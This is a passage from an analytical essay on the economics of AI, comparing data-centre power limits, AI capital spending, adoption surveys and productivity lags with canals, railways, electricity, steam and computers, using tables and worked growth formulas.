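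Construction times for the plant itself vary widely. Builders can put up a solar farm in a year or two. A gas plant takes two or three years once the turbines arrive, but by 2025 the main manufacturers had several years of orders to fill. Reactors take the longest. Construction of the two newest units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began in 2013, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024. If AI did need a denser fuel, countries that build reactors at this speed would find it hard to avoid a delay of at least ten years.

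The length of a surge depends less on these waits than on how many projects the supply of turbines, transformers, skilled workers and permits can support in parallel, and on how quickly that supply can grow. Developers can build hundreds of plants and lines at once, just as railway companies laid track in many places at the same time. A six-year wait delays the first power from a new line by six years, but it does not determine whether the whole expansion takes ten years or forty.

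If data centres' demand for electricity kept growing at 17% a year, it would reach a tenth of today's world output in about twelve years. More efficient chips and models could delay that, although they might also increase the use of computing by making it cheaper. On these figures, electricity supply could slow AI by years in places where the grid is full, but that is no reason to expect a surge lasting half a century.

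Some companies have avoided the wait for a full grid connection. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed its first large cluster of AI chips in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days, using mobile gas turbines for power before the full grid connection was ready. Local residents objected to the pollution, and small turbines burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a large modern plant. xAI accepted these drawbacks because the turbines were available immediately.

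## Investment records from the canal boom to AI data centres

Earlier investment booms matched the AI boom in both size and speed. In 1847 British investors put 7.3% of national output into railways, about three times the share of American output that four technology companies plan to spend on data centres and other equipment in 2026. Canal builders in the 1790s, railway builders in the 1840s and AI companies since 2023 all at least quadrupled their annual spending in about three years.

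### Four booms on one scale

Sums of money from different centuries are hard to compare directly. Adjusted for consumer prices, the £43.9 million invested in railways in 1847 is roughly £5 billion today, or about 1% of the AI plans, but Britain's economy was much smaller and poorer then. Dividing investment by national output shows the share of its output a country spent on building. By that measure, a boom equivalent to Britain's railway boom would cost the United States about $2.3 trillion in 2026.

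Ginarlis (1970) estimated annual canal spending in *Road and Waterway Investment in Britain, 1750-1850*, using surviving company accounts and applying their average cost per mile to waterways whose accounts are lost. Spending rose from £0.19 million in 1790–91 to £0.81 million in 1793–94, about 0.4% of national output. Even then, parishes spent more on local roads. Canal spending reached £0.88 million at the end of the decade, but after adjusting for wartime inflation it had fallen. The series includes some repairs and excludes payments for land, because buying land creates no new asset. Land made up only 7% of the cost of the Huddersfield canal, so including it would probably change the estimates little.

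*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts British railway investment at £5.0 million in 1844 and £43.9 million in 1847, when national output was £604 million.

During the telecom boom, American carriers raised their capital spending from roughly $50 billion in 1996 to about $120 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of output. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance fibre networks cost on the order of $100 billion. European companies spent a similar amount on licences for third-generation mobile networks, but that money went to governments and, like the canal companies' payments for land, did not fund construction.

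Capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon was roughly $150 billion in 2023. It rose to $410 billion in 2025, and the companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Tom's Hardware, 2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (*Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, Fortune, July 2026), and Google's parent company raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion (*Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, SiliconANGLE, July 2026). These totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, but leave out other large AI builders such as Oracle and xAI.

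| Boom | Growth in annual spending | Highest annual spending | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| British canals | 4.3 times in 3 years, from 1790–91 | £0.88 million, in 1799–1800 | 0.4% |
| British railways | 8.8 times in 3 years, from 1844 | £43.9 million | 7.3% |
| American telecoms | 2.4 times in 4 years, from 1996 | About $120 billion | 1.2% |
| AI, four American companies | 4.8 times in 3 years, from 2023, with no peak yet | $410 billion in 2025, $725 billion planned for 2026 | 1.3%, then 2.3% |

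The AI percentages are shares of American output, although the four companies build and sell worldwide. Their planned spending for 2026 equals about 0.6% of world output. The gap with the railways is even wider as a share of investment. Railways took half of all British investment in 1847, whereas the AI companies' planned spending equals roughly a tenth of American investment.

*110 years of future*, a book by the Italian construction company Salini Impregilo, puts transport at about 15% of British capital formation in the 1820s and 40–45% in the late 1840s. Other estimates support both figures fairly well. Ginarlis's total for roads and waterways in 1829–30 is £3.9 million, or 16% of the £25 million that Odlyzko gives for all British investment in 1830. Railways alone took 43% of investment from 1845 to 1849. Adding roads and waterways raises transport's share to almost half, though some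 of the spending on them was for repairs.

### What investors lost and what remained

Canal investors had mixed results. Ginarlis cites the historian William Jackman's estimate that, judged by dividends, between half and two-thirds of British canals did not justify their cost. Some never attracted the traffic their promoters expected. Others did very well. In 1814–15, for example, the Glamorgan canal paid £8,000 in dividends while spending about £3,000 on repairs.

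Enthusiasm for new canals collapsed much sooner than construction did. Parliament authorised companies to raise £3.16 million in 1793–94 but only £0.38 million two years later. Spending hardly fell over the same period, because a half-built canal earned nothing and the companies had to finish what they had started. *The Long-Run Evolution of Infrastructure Services* (Goldsmith, 2014) reports that the network eventually exceeded 6,400 km and describes the arrival of railways as a financial disaster for the canals. Railway companies came to control about a third of the mileage, according to a 1955 official account quoted by Tring Local History Museum.

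Railway shareholders suffered a slower and more painful decline. They paid a small deposit for each share and owed the rest in instalments, which the company could demand as building progressed. This helps explain why construction spending kept rising until 1847 even though share prices peaked in mid-1845 and fell for about four years, a pattern described in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that lines also tended to cost 50% to 100% more than the roughly £20,000 a mile that promoters had promised.

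The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that were originally priced at £50, rose as high as £120, and were worth £20 by late 1849. Parliament had approved about 8,000 miles of new line during the railway mania, and companies had built about 4,000 of them by the early 1850s, giving Britain an excellent transport system. The economic historian Gary Hawke later estimated that railway investment between 1830 and 1870 earned society 15–20% a year, including the benefits to passengers and freight customers, and much of that gain went to people who had never owned railway shares.

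The telecom crash followed a similar course. The Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and the carriers Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt. Most of the new fibre lay unused for years. Later owners bought some of it cheaply and used it to carry video and cloud-computing traffic.

### How long the assets last

A canal can carry boats for a century or more, whereas technology companies generally assume in their accounts that a server lasts five or six years, and a new generation of AI chips can make an old one uneconomic sooner. Money spent on servers therefore leaves behind much less lasting infrastructure than the same amount spent on canals.

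Suppose two-thirds of data-centre spending goes on servers that last five years, and the rest on buildings and power equipment that last thirty. If each asset loses value evenly over its lifetime, 28% of the original value remains after five years and 22% after ten. A canal that lasts a hundred years would still have 90% of its value after ten.

In Perez's theory, a crash leaves cheap infrastructure for others to use. This comforting idea applies less well to AI data centres because their chips become outdated quickly. Unused fibre stayed usable until customers needed it. If demand for AI took five years to recover from a crash, new owners would inherit useful buildings and grid connections, but most of the chips would be obsolete.

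The short life of chips also lets a data centre's owner correct a poor choice within a few years. Goldsmith points out that British canal builders kept costs down by making their canals narrow, which prevented later owners from using larger barges. Newer chips also do more work for the same money, so the stock of computing power can keep growing even if annual spending levels off.

### Has the frenzy arrived?

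Perez's theory predicts a frenzy of building, then a crash, before the technology comes into broad use. The railway boom of the 1840s fits this well, but the one in the mid-1830s does not. The earlier boom drew about £70 million of investment, roughly half as much as the later mania, and share prices collapsed early. But the lines attracted enough traffic that by 1843–44 their investors had done better than holders of government bonds. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, presents the 1830s boom as a giant speculative mania that succeeded, and thinks that Perez's failure to discuss it calls parts of her book into question.

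The objection is fair, although the crash Perez describes did come a decade later. The earlier success helped cause it, because investors in the 1840s expected new lines to do as well as the first ones. If today's data centres turn out to be profitable, they could also encourage a later, more reckless boom. The crash of the 1840s did not end railway speculation. Odlyzko describes another mania in the 1860s that involved about as much money, though a smaller share of output. It came in the middle of what Perez counts as the railway age's calmer years.

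AI finance in 2026 shows some signs of a frenzy. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, September 2026) relays a report that the company hoped to raise money at a valuation about two-thirds higher than in March. But AI companies also have large and fast-growing sales. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (Reuters, August 2026) and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) both rely on unnamed sources. If these reports are right, the two companies together were taking in about $135 billion a year.

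Whether that is enough depends on how long the spending continues. With the asset lives assumed above, the assets bought with the $725 billion planned for 2026 would lose about $105 billion in value a year over the following five years. If their owners spent as much every year for five years, the annual loss would reach about $520 billion, before they paid for electricity or staff. Income from OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to cover all of this, since Google and Meta also use their computers for search and advertising. Even so, AI revenue would have to keep growing very quickly to justify several more years of building on this scale.

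A boom can also overshoot without fraud or panic. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, use a simple model of supply (x), demand (y) and investment (z):

dx/dt = bz − mx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

dz/dt = αxy − cz

Investment adds to supply, which shrinks at the rate m. Demand grows along a logistic curve towards a ceiling, u, and falls as supply meets it. Supply and demand together (αxy) attract new investment, which otherwise fades at the rate c. New supply takes time to arrive, so investors can keep building for customers whose needs others have already met. Supply then exceeds demand, investment falls, and the cycle can begin again once demand recovers.

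Roman and Bertolotti find that these cycles appear when investment is too high, and warn of a new "AI winter", a period when interest and funding largely disappear. But they compare their models with data on microprocessors, language models and trade in digital collectibles, which cannot show whether data-centre spending is too high.

There had been no general crash in AI investment by early October 2026. This does not count against Carlota Perez's theory, because she has given no date for one. A crash alone would not confirm it either, because the theory also requires broad use of the technology afterwards. In an article that Perez lists on her website, Lü Peng draws on her work to warn that if a technology never becomes good enough to be viable, the bursting of its bubble is an end rather than a turning point.

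### Cash and debt

People who doubt that AI will repeat the earlier crashes often point to the finances of the companies investing in it. The four companies' operations brought in about $550 billion in cash in their 2025 financial years, more than the $410 billion they invested. Many telecom carriers, by contrast, had borrowed heavily to build networks before they had customers. Microsoft or Google could write off a year's data centres and stay in business.

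The argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. The $725 billion planned for 2026 is about 30% more than the previous year's cash flow. Unless their income has grown as fast, the companies must borrow, use savings or return less money to shareholders. Borrowing had already increased in 2025, when Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in one month. Meta arranged about $27 billion of financing for a data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, an arrangement that kept most of the debt off Meta's balance sheet. The companies that develop AI models also depend much more on outside investors than Google or Microsoft does.

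The railway record suggests that low debt offers only limited protection. British railway companies raised most of their money by selling shares, and their shareholders still lost heavily. When a company pays for a data centre in cash, a failed investment is less likely to bring down banks, but the company still loses money if the data centre doesn't earn back its cost.

### Building and use

Rapid investment shows that companies can install part of a new system within a few years, but not how soon the system will be complete. The railway mania produced about 4,000 miles of line, about a fifth of the 20,000 miles in Britain's network at its peak, around 1920. Goldsmith finds that Britain reached half of its final mileage by 1863, and that some European countries took up to fifty years longer to reach the same stage.

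Investment figures are also a poor measure of how much people use what companies build. Accountants record a chip when a company buys it, whether the company uses it to answer customers' questions, uses it to train the next model or leaves it idle. In 2000 they counted unused fibre the same way as fibre full of traffic.

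## Surveys and usage counts of how fast AI is being adopted

In early October 2026, 24.6% of American businesses with employees said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. If AI keeps spreading at the past year's pace and eventually reaches every business, it will take about nine years to go from 10% to 90% of them. By a rough estimate, the same rise took 16 years for personal computers in American homes. For canals, it took 31 years. But the 24.6% comes from a yes-or-no question, and a firm can answer yes if one employee has used a chatbot to edit an email.

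### What the surveys ask

The main American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau samples 1.2 million businesses and contacts a different 200,000 every two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that about 20,000 replied to each round in late 2025.

At first the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025 (Esposito and Zhang, 2026, *AI and the Two Margins of Work*). In November 2025 the bureau began to ask about AI "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing and accounting, and the share rose to 17.3%. The new wording therefore added about seven percentage points, more than the growth over the previous two years.

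The wording changed again in October 2026, a change that Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces to a presidential order. The bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this is the new name for AI. The new name seems to have made little difference so far. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the Census results, puts the share at 24.6% in the last survey with the old name and at 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

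Other researchers survey workers or executives, or look at payments. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey 5,000 to 6,000 people every quarter. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed 1,032 executives in November 2025. Ramp, a payments company, tracks which of its business customers paid for an AI product each month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's figures with the Census results and a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Inc. Russia reports Ramp's figure for October.

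| Measure | Who is counted | What counts as adoption | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | American businesses with employees | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Employed American adults | Yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 45% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Ramp | More than 85,000 American businesses | A payment for AI that month | 56.8% (October 2026) |
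| Atlanta Fed | American firms, weighted by employment | Any of seven technologies, including robotics | 78% (November 2025) |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% (mid-2026) |

Firm size explains part of the gap between the Census and Atlanta Fed figures. The main Census figure gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the jobs, and they use AI more than most smaller firms do. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that weighting the Census replies by employment raised the AI use rate from 18% to 32% for the winter of 2025–26.

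That still leaves a 46-point gap between two employment-weighted figures from nearly the same months. Allen thinks differences in who was sampled matter most, but most of this gap must have other causes. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* emphasises how the surveys measure AI use, an explanation that fits these numbers better. An executive who sees robotics and machine learning on a list may remember uses that a general question about AI would not bring to mind. Allen also points out that executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

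### From percentages to a 10-to-90 time

A survey share, F, can go into the same substitution formula that Grübler used for cars and horses. If every business eventually adopts AI, two shares measured T years apart give the growth constant:

b = [ln(F₂ / (1 − F₂)) − ln(F₁ / (1 − F₁))] / T

The Census share was about 18% in late 2025 and 22% in July 2026, roughly eight months later. The calculation is then:

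ln(0.22 / 0.78) − ln(0.18 / 0.82) = −1.266 + 1.516 ≈ 0.251

b = 0.251 / 0.667 ≈ 0.376 a year

Δt = 4.39 / 0.376 ≈ 12 years

If only half of all businesses ever use AI, the two shares become 36% and 44% of the ceiling, and Δt falls to about 9 years. A survey error of one percentage point has a similar effect. If the second share were 21%, Δt would be about 15 years, and if it were 23%, about 9.5. Errors of this size are realistic. In early 2026 the measured share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% in two weeks and was back at 18.9% a month later. So many firms are unlikely to have given up AI and then returned to it.

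Two points cannot determine the shape of a curve, because a straight line and logistic curves with many different ceilings all pass exactly through both. More surveys reduce the effect of random error but do not show where the ceiling is. The bureau ran 24 surveys with the same wording between November 2025 and early October 2026. One row of the table gives a curve fitted to all 24, and the other rows use only the first and last shares.

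| Series | Change in share | Period | Δt with a 100% ceiling | Δt with a 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, goods or services | 3.7% to 10% | 25 months | 9 years | 8 years |
| Census, any function (two rounded shares) | 18% to 22% | 8 months | 12 years | 9 years |
| Census, any function (all 24 surveys) | 17.3% to 24.6% | 10.5 months | 9 years | 6.5 years |
| Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 33% to 45% | Just under 2 years | 16 years | 5 years |

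Assuming a 100% ceiling, both Census questions give a Δt of about nine years, even though the broader one found far more users. This is some evidence that the wording affects the level of adoption measured more than the pace. But the pace was not steady, since the first twelve surveys with the broader question imply a Δt of about 11 years and the last twelve less than 7. On a true logistic curve, both halves would give the same Δt, apart from survey error.

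The estimated speed of adoption among workers depends much more on the assumed ceiling, because 45% is already close to half. If nearly everyone will eventually use generative AI at work, it is spreading no faster than personal computers did in American homes. If only about half the workforce ever will, adoption is almost complete. Nobody knows which ceiling is closer to the truth. At the end of 2025 the Census share was 37% among information businesses but 8% among hotels and restaurants, and it is hard to say how much use a small restaurant will ever have for AI.

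Forecasts based on firms' expectations reach only six months ahead, but they don't require assuming a ceiling on adoption. In the winter of 2025–26, businesses in the Census survey expected AI use to reach 22% within six months, and between May and July it rose from about 20% to 21.8%. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, found that firms had also anticipated a faster rise in early 2025.

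### Four technologies on one clock

Comparing how many people used each technology at the same age is a fairer way to set AI against older technologies. Esposito and Zhang do this for electricity, the personal computer, the internet and AI. They measure each technology's age from what they call the first usable product: the power line from Niagara Falls to Buffalo in 1896, the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, the commercial internet in 1995, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in February 2019. They also date the arrival of a version for the mass market, using the IBM PC in 1981 for personal computers and ChatGPT in November 2022 for AI.

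| Technology | Share of workers using it | Years after first usable product | Years after mass-market version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 33% (mid-2024) | 5 | 1.5 |
| Generative AI | 45% (second quarter of 2026) | 7 | 3.5 |
| Internet | 16% (1997) | 2 | None marked |
| Internet | 26% (2000) | 5 | None marked |
| Internet | 42% (2001) | 6 | None marked |
| Computer | 25% (1984) | 7 | 3 |
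| Computer | 46% (1993) | 16 | 12 |

Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI's spread at work has been "fast but not without precedent". Seven years after GPT-2, generative AI had reached about the same share of workers as the internet had at a similar age. Computers took sixteen years to reach that share. Electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened.

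The comparison with the computer is convincing, since AI is well ahead whichever start date is used. The comparison with the internet depends on treating GPT-2 as the first usable product, which was an odd choice. GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs, but hardly anyone outside AI research used it for work. The internet count starts in 1995, after universities had been using the network for years, and ChatGPT seems a closer match for that date. Counted from ChatGPT, generative AI reached 45% of workers in three and a half years, while the internet had reached 26% after five.

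Even so, internet use at work grew faster in at least one year. The share of workers using the internet rose by 16 points between the 2000 and 2001 surveys, whereas generative AI took almost two years to gain 12 points from a slightly higher starting level. Differences between the two internet surveys may explain part of the 16-point jump. The share of workers using the internet was still 42% in 2003, which shows the risk of extrapolating from the AI data.

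The pattern is similar at home. Between 39% and 45% of American adults were using generative AI five to six years after GPT-2's release. Home internet access took about five years to reach that level, personal computers took 22 and electric service took 26. Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than their workers, as they did with electricity and the computer.

These series differ in what they measure. The home figures for AI count adults, while those for the older technologies count households, and a household counts if one person in it has a computer. The difference is greatest for electricity in factories, which is measured as a share of the power used. A factory with one electric motor and a hundred steam-driven machines would add very little to that share, but a business with one chatbot user counts in full in the Census survey.

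### What counts as use

The share of power supplied by electric motors measures depth of adoption. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours in which people use it, which the estimate Narayanan cites put between 0.5% and 3.5%. The figure is probably higher now. But if the two measures are roughly comparable, AI in the mid-2020s was closer to electricity's position in the 1890s, when motors supplied about 1% of the power in a typical industry, than a survey share of 45% suggests.

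Surveys also show that many people who use AI don't use it much. In November 2025, 40.7% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Among the executives in the Atlanta Fed survey, 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours. An executive who spends an hour a week with a chatbot has adopted AI by the usual definition, but has changed very little about how the company works. A worker with a computer on the desk in 1984 may well have used it most days, so comparing the two technologies at the same age could make AI adoption look further along than it is.

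Estimates of growth in daily AI use depend on which months are compared. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that daily use at work had barely moved, from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025. Using the same survey, Allen finds that daily use rose by about a third in the year to November 2025, from roughly 9% to 12%. Each comparison starts from a single quarter, and the two starting figures differ by about three points.

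Mint also pointed to falling AI use at large firms in the Census data, but that decline did not last. Under the broader question, the share of firms with at least 250 employees that used AI rose from around 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% by October, according to Willison's averages of six surveys.

Firms that use AI often confine it to a few tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 64% of small-business workers who use AI mainly want help with their own drafting, summarising and brainstorming, while 6% automate whole workflows with little human involvement. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 former participants in its small-business programme, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated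 it into their core operations. The gap between those two figures is more informative than the 86% itself, which is probably too high for small businesses in general because people who have taken a bank's business course are not typical owners.

Spending varies even more than frequency. In October 2026 the median business in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, less than the monthly price of many single subscriptions. Among the 1% of businesses that spent the most, the median was $10,200 per employee. Ramp's chief economist estimates that about 1% of the businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group, according to Inc. Russia. Software engineering accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Ramp's customers tend to be early users of financial technology, and its data exclude free accounts, so the exact figures may not hold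 for other businesses.

Heavy users can therefore transform a few kinds of work while the average firm hardly changes. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds signs of this in the volume of text that OpenAI's models process, which rose fiftyfold between November 2023 and October 2024 while the number of ChatGPT users roughly tripled. The average per user may have risen almost twentyfold, though some of that could be longer answers rather than more use. The share of ChatGPT users who paid fell from about 5.5% in January 2024 (6 million of 110 million) to 4% in April 2025 (20 million of 500 million).

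### Is AI the fastest-adopted technology in history?

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) calls AI "the fastest-diffusing technology in human history". Its evidence is that generative AI gained hundreds of millions of users within one or two years, whereas personal computers took nearly two decades to reach about 10% of the world's population and the internet took 25 years to reach half. This compares a number of users with shares of the population. In a world of about eight billion people, 400 million users would be only 5%.

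ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, nearly 9% of the world's population, and reached that share much faster than the personal computer did. But most of those users paid nothing, while a computer in the 1980s cost more than many people earned in a month.

In a more careful comparison, Epoch AI took the time that older products needed to reach a given share of American households, extended the downward trend to 2022, and predicted that a new product would take about 8 years to reach 10% and 10.5 years to reach 30%. By its estimate, ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans in just under two years and 30% about six months later. The 30% figure may be too high. Epoch estimates American users from the country's share of visits to the ChatGPT website, and applying the 15.7% share that it uses for daily visitors to the 500 million users of April 2025 gives 23% of the population. Either figure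 is far ahead of the prediction, but the older products were mainly household appliances and other electronics that people had to buy.

AI's lead in adoption speed shrinks or disappears when it is compared with newer digital products. Epoch AI acknowledges that the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads may have reached 100 million users faster than ChatGPT did. Threads could draw on existing Instagram users, and few would argue that its growth made it more important than the telephone. Goldschlag notes that the share of American adults using social media rose from 5% to more than 40% between 2005 and 2010. Assuming a 100% ceiling, that gives a Δt of just under nine years, about the same as for AI among American businesses.

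On these figures, generative AI is one of the fastest-adopted technologies ever. Its adoption at work has probably been faster than that of the computer or the internet, if counted from the release of ChatGPT. There is no good evidence that it is the fastest by every measure. The claim is weakest for depth of use, because the surveys go back only a few years and have few historical equivalents.

Comparing ChatGPT's growth with that of the railways makes the railways' growth look misleadingly slow, because a railway company had to raise money, buy land and lay track before it could carry its first passenger. Opening a chatbot account is more like buying a first train ticket in a town that already has a station.

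The most useful comparison for the wider economy is with businesses that reorganised around a new technology. Goldschlag reports that electricity's share of horsepower in American manufacturing rose from 9% in 1909 to 53% in 1929. Assuming a 100% ceiling, that implies a Δt of about 36 years, four times the estimate for AI among businesses. The electricity figure reflects the slow replacement of machines and factory layouts, while the AI figure includes firms that use AI without having changed their equipment or how they organise work.

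## How long adoption takes to raise output

American factory owners began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Steam took even longer to raise British output, and computers took between 15 and 45 years, depending on when the count starts. If AI follows any of these precedents, four years after the launch of ChatGPT is too early to expect a visible effect on national output.

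### Electric motors in old factories

The economic historian Paul David (1990) made electrification the standard example of this delay when he used it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers had apparently done so little for productivity by the end of the 1980s. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

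In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traces how factories moved from this arrangement to a separate motor for each machine between 1880 and 1930. At first, owners often replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but changed the work little. Many then moved to "group drive", with several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines.

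The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Managers could place machines in the order the work was done instead of along a shaft. Materials moved through the plant faster, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others. Buildings also became cheaper, because they could have a single storey and their walls no longer had to support heavy shafting.

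Most owners had good reason to wait. A factory with a sound steam engine and a full set of shafts still made money, and its owner would have had to scrap much of this equipment to get the full benefit of electricity. Many companies therefore adopted unit drive only when they built new plants, which they did in large numbers in the 1920s.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, measured the result using total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Over that last decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. The share of nearly 80% is higher than the 53% that Goldschlag reports for 1929, probably because it includes motors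 that ran on a factory's own generator. TFP growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which points to a common cause.

Rising wages were a common cause alongside electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Regional power companies also cut their prices in real terms after 1914, and David and Wright argue that expensive labour and cheap power reinforced each other. The forty-year delay therefore reflects American conditions as well as the technology, and it could have been longer or shorter under different conditions.

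### Steam and the computer

Steam took even longer to raise output. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate steam's contribution to British growth. A new kind of equipment raises output per worker both because workers have more of it and because the equipment improves.

contribution = (share of national income earned by the equipment × growth of the equipment per worker) + gain from cheaper or better equipment

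Steam engines and railways together added 0.38 percentage points a year to British growth from 1850 to 1870. Railways contributed 0.26 points. The growing use of steam engines in factories and mines contributed 0.06, which is their share of British income (about 1.2%) multiplied by the annual growth in steam horsepower per worker (5.2%). Better engines contributed the other 0.06.

The same formula explains the delay. Horsepower per worker grew almost as fast between 1760 and 1800, at 4.3% a year, but income from steam engines was only 0.1% of national income, so the extra engines added just 0.004 percentage points to annual growth.

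The table compares steam with computers and telecommunications in the United States, for which Crafts used estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| Technology and period | Percentage points added to yearly growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|
| Steam in Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam in Britain, 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam in Britain, 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam in Britain, 1850–70 | 0.38 |
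| Steam in Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers and telecoms in the United States, 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Computers and telecoms in the United States, 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Computers and telecoms in the United States, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam engines also improved slowly. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do the work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century could do with 5. In a Lancashire textile mill, a year of steam power cost about £20 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870.

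In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The table helps explain why. Computers and telecoms already added 0.68 percentage points a year from 1974 to 1990, half of all American productivity growth and more than steam ever added in Britain. Total growth looked poor because the rest of the economy contributed so little. Part of the gap with steam arises because American statisticians allow generously for improvements in computer quality, but Crafts estimates that this adds only about 0.2 points.

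The computer's delay was therefore in the acceleration of total productivity, which grew by 1.36% a year from 1974 to 1990 and by 2.43% from 1996 to 2001. The boom was also short, so a long wait does not guarantee a long period of gains. Goldman Sachs dates the boom to 1996–2005, and Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, calls its end disappointingly early.

### The lags compared

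| Technology | Start | Gains appear | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769, Watt's patent | 1850, start of the peak period | 81 years |
| Railways alone, Britain | 1830, Liverpool–Manchester line opens | 1850, start of the peak period | 20 years |
| Electricity, United States | 1882, first commercial power stations | 1919 | 37 years |
| Electricity, United States | 1894, 1% of factory power | 1919 | 25 years |
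| Computers, United States | 1951, first commercial computers | 1996 | 45 years |
| Computers, United States | 1971, microprocessor | 1996 | 25 years |
| Computers, United States | 1981, IBM PC | 1996 | 15 years |
| Generative AI | 2022, ChatGPT | Not yet clear | 4 years so far |

The end dates are also uncertain. In the published version of his steam study, Crafts (2004) puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention instead of eighty. The difference is about as long as the peak period itself.

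Some writers think the lags are getting shorter. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, argues that society has become better at exploiting new technologies. He notes that computers raised productivity sooner than steam did, and expects AI to do so faster than earlier technologies. Crafts's figures support the comparison with steam, but the trend across steam, electricity and computers depends on the choice of start dates. The 15-year lag for computers starts from a cheap, mass-produced machine, while the lags of 81 years for steam and 37 for electricity start from early versions that few people could use. Counting computers from 1951 gives a longer lag than electricity's.

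### The productivity J-curve

One reason for these lags is that reorganisation takes up workers' time before it produces anything that statisticians count. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modelled this effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A company that adopts a new technology must also invest in complements such as new procedures, training and software. Much of this spending creates a lasting asset, but national accounts often treat it as an ordinary cost. As a result, measured productivity dips and later rises, like the letter J.

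Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the work around AI. They then return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise the company's output by 5%.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Measured output | Output with the redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
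| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 105 |

Measured output per worker falls by 10% in the first year, although everyone is still doing useful work. In the third year it jumps by almost 17%, but the real gain is 5%. Official figures are too low while the company invests and too high when it collects the benefit. The figures for the first two years would have been the same if the redesign had failed, so a dip is not evidence that a boom will follow.

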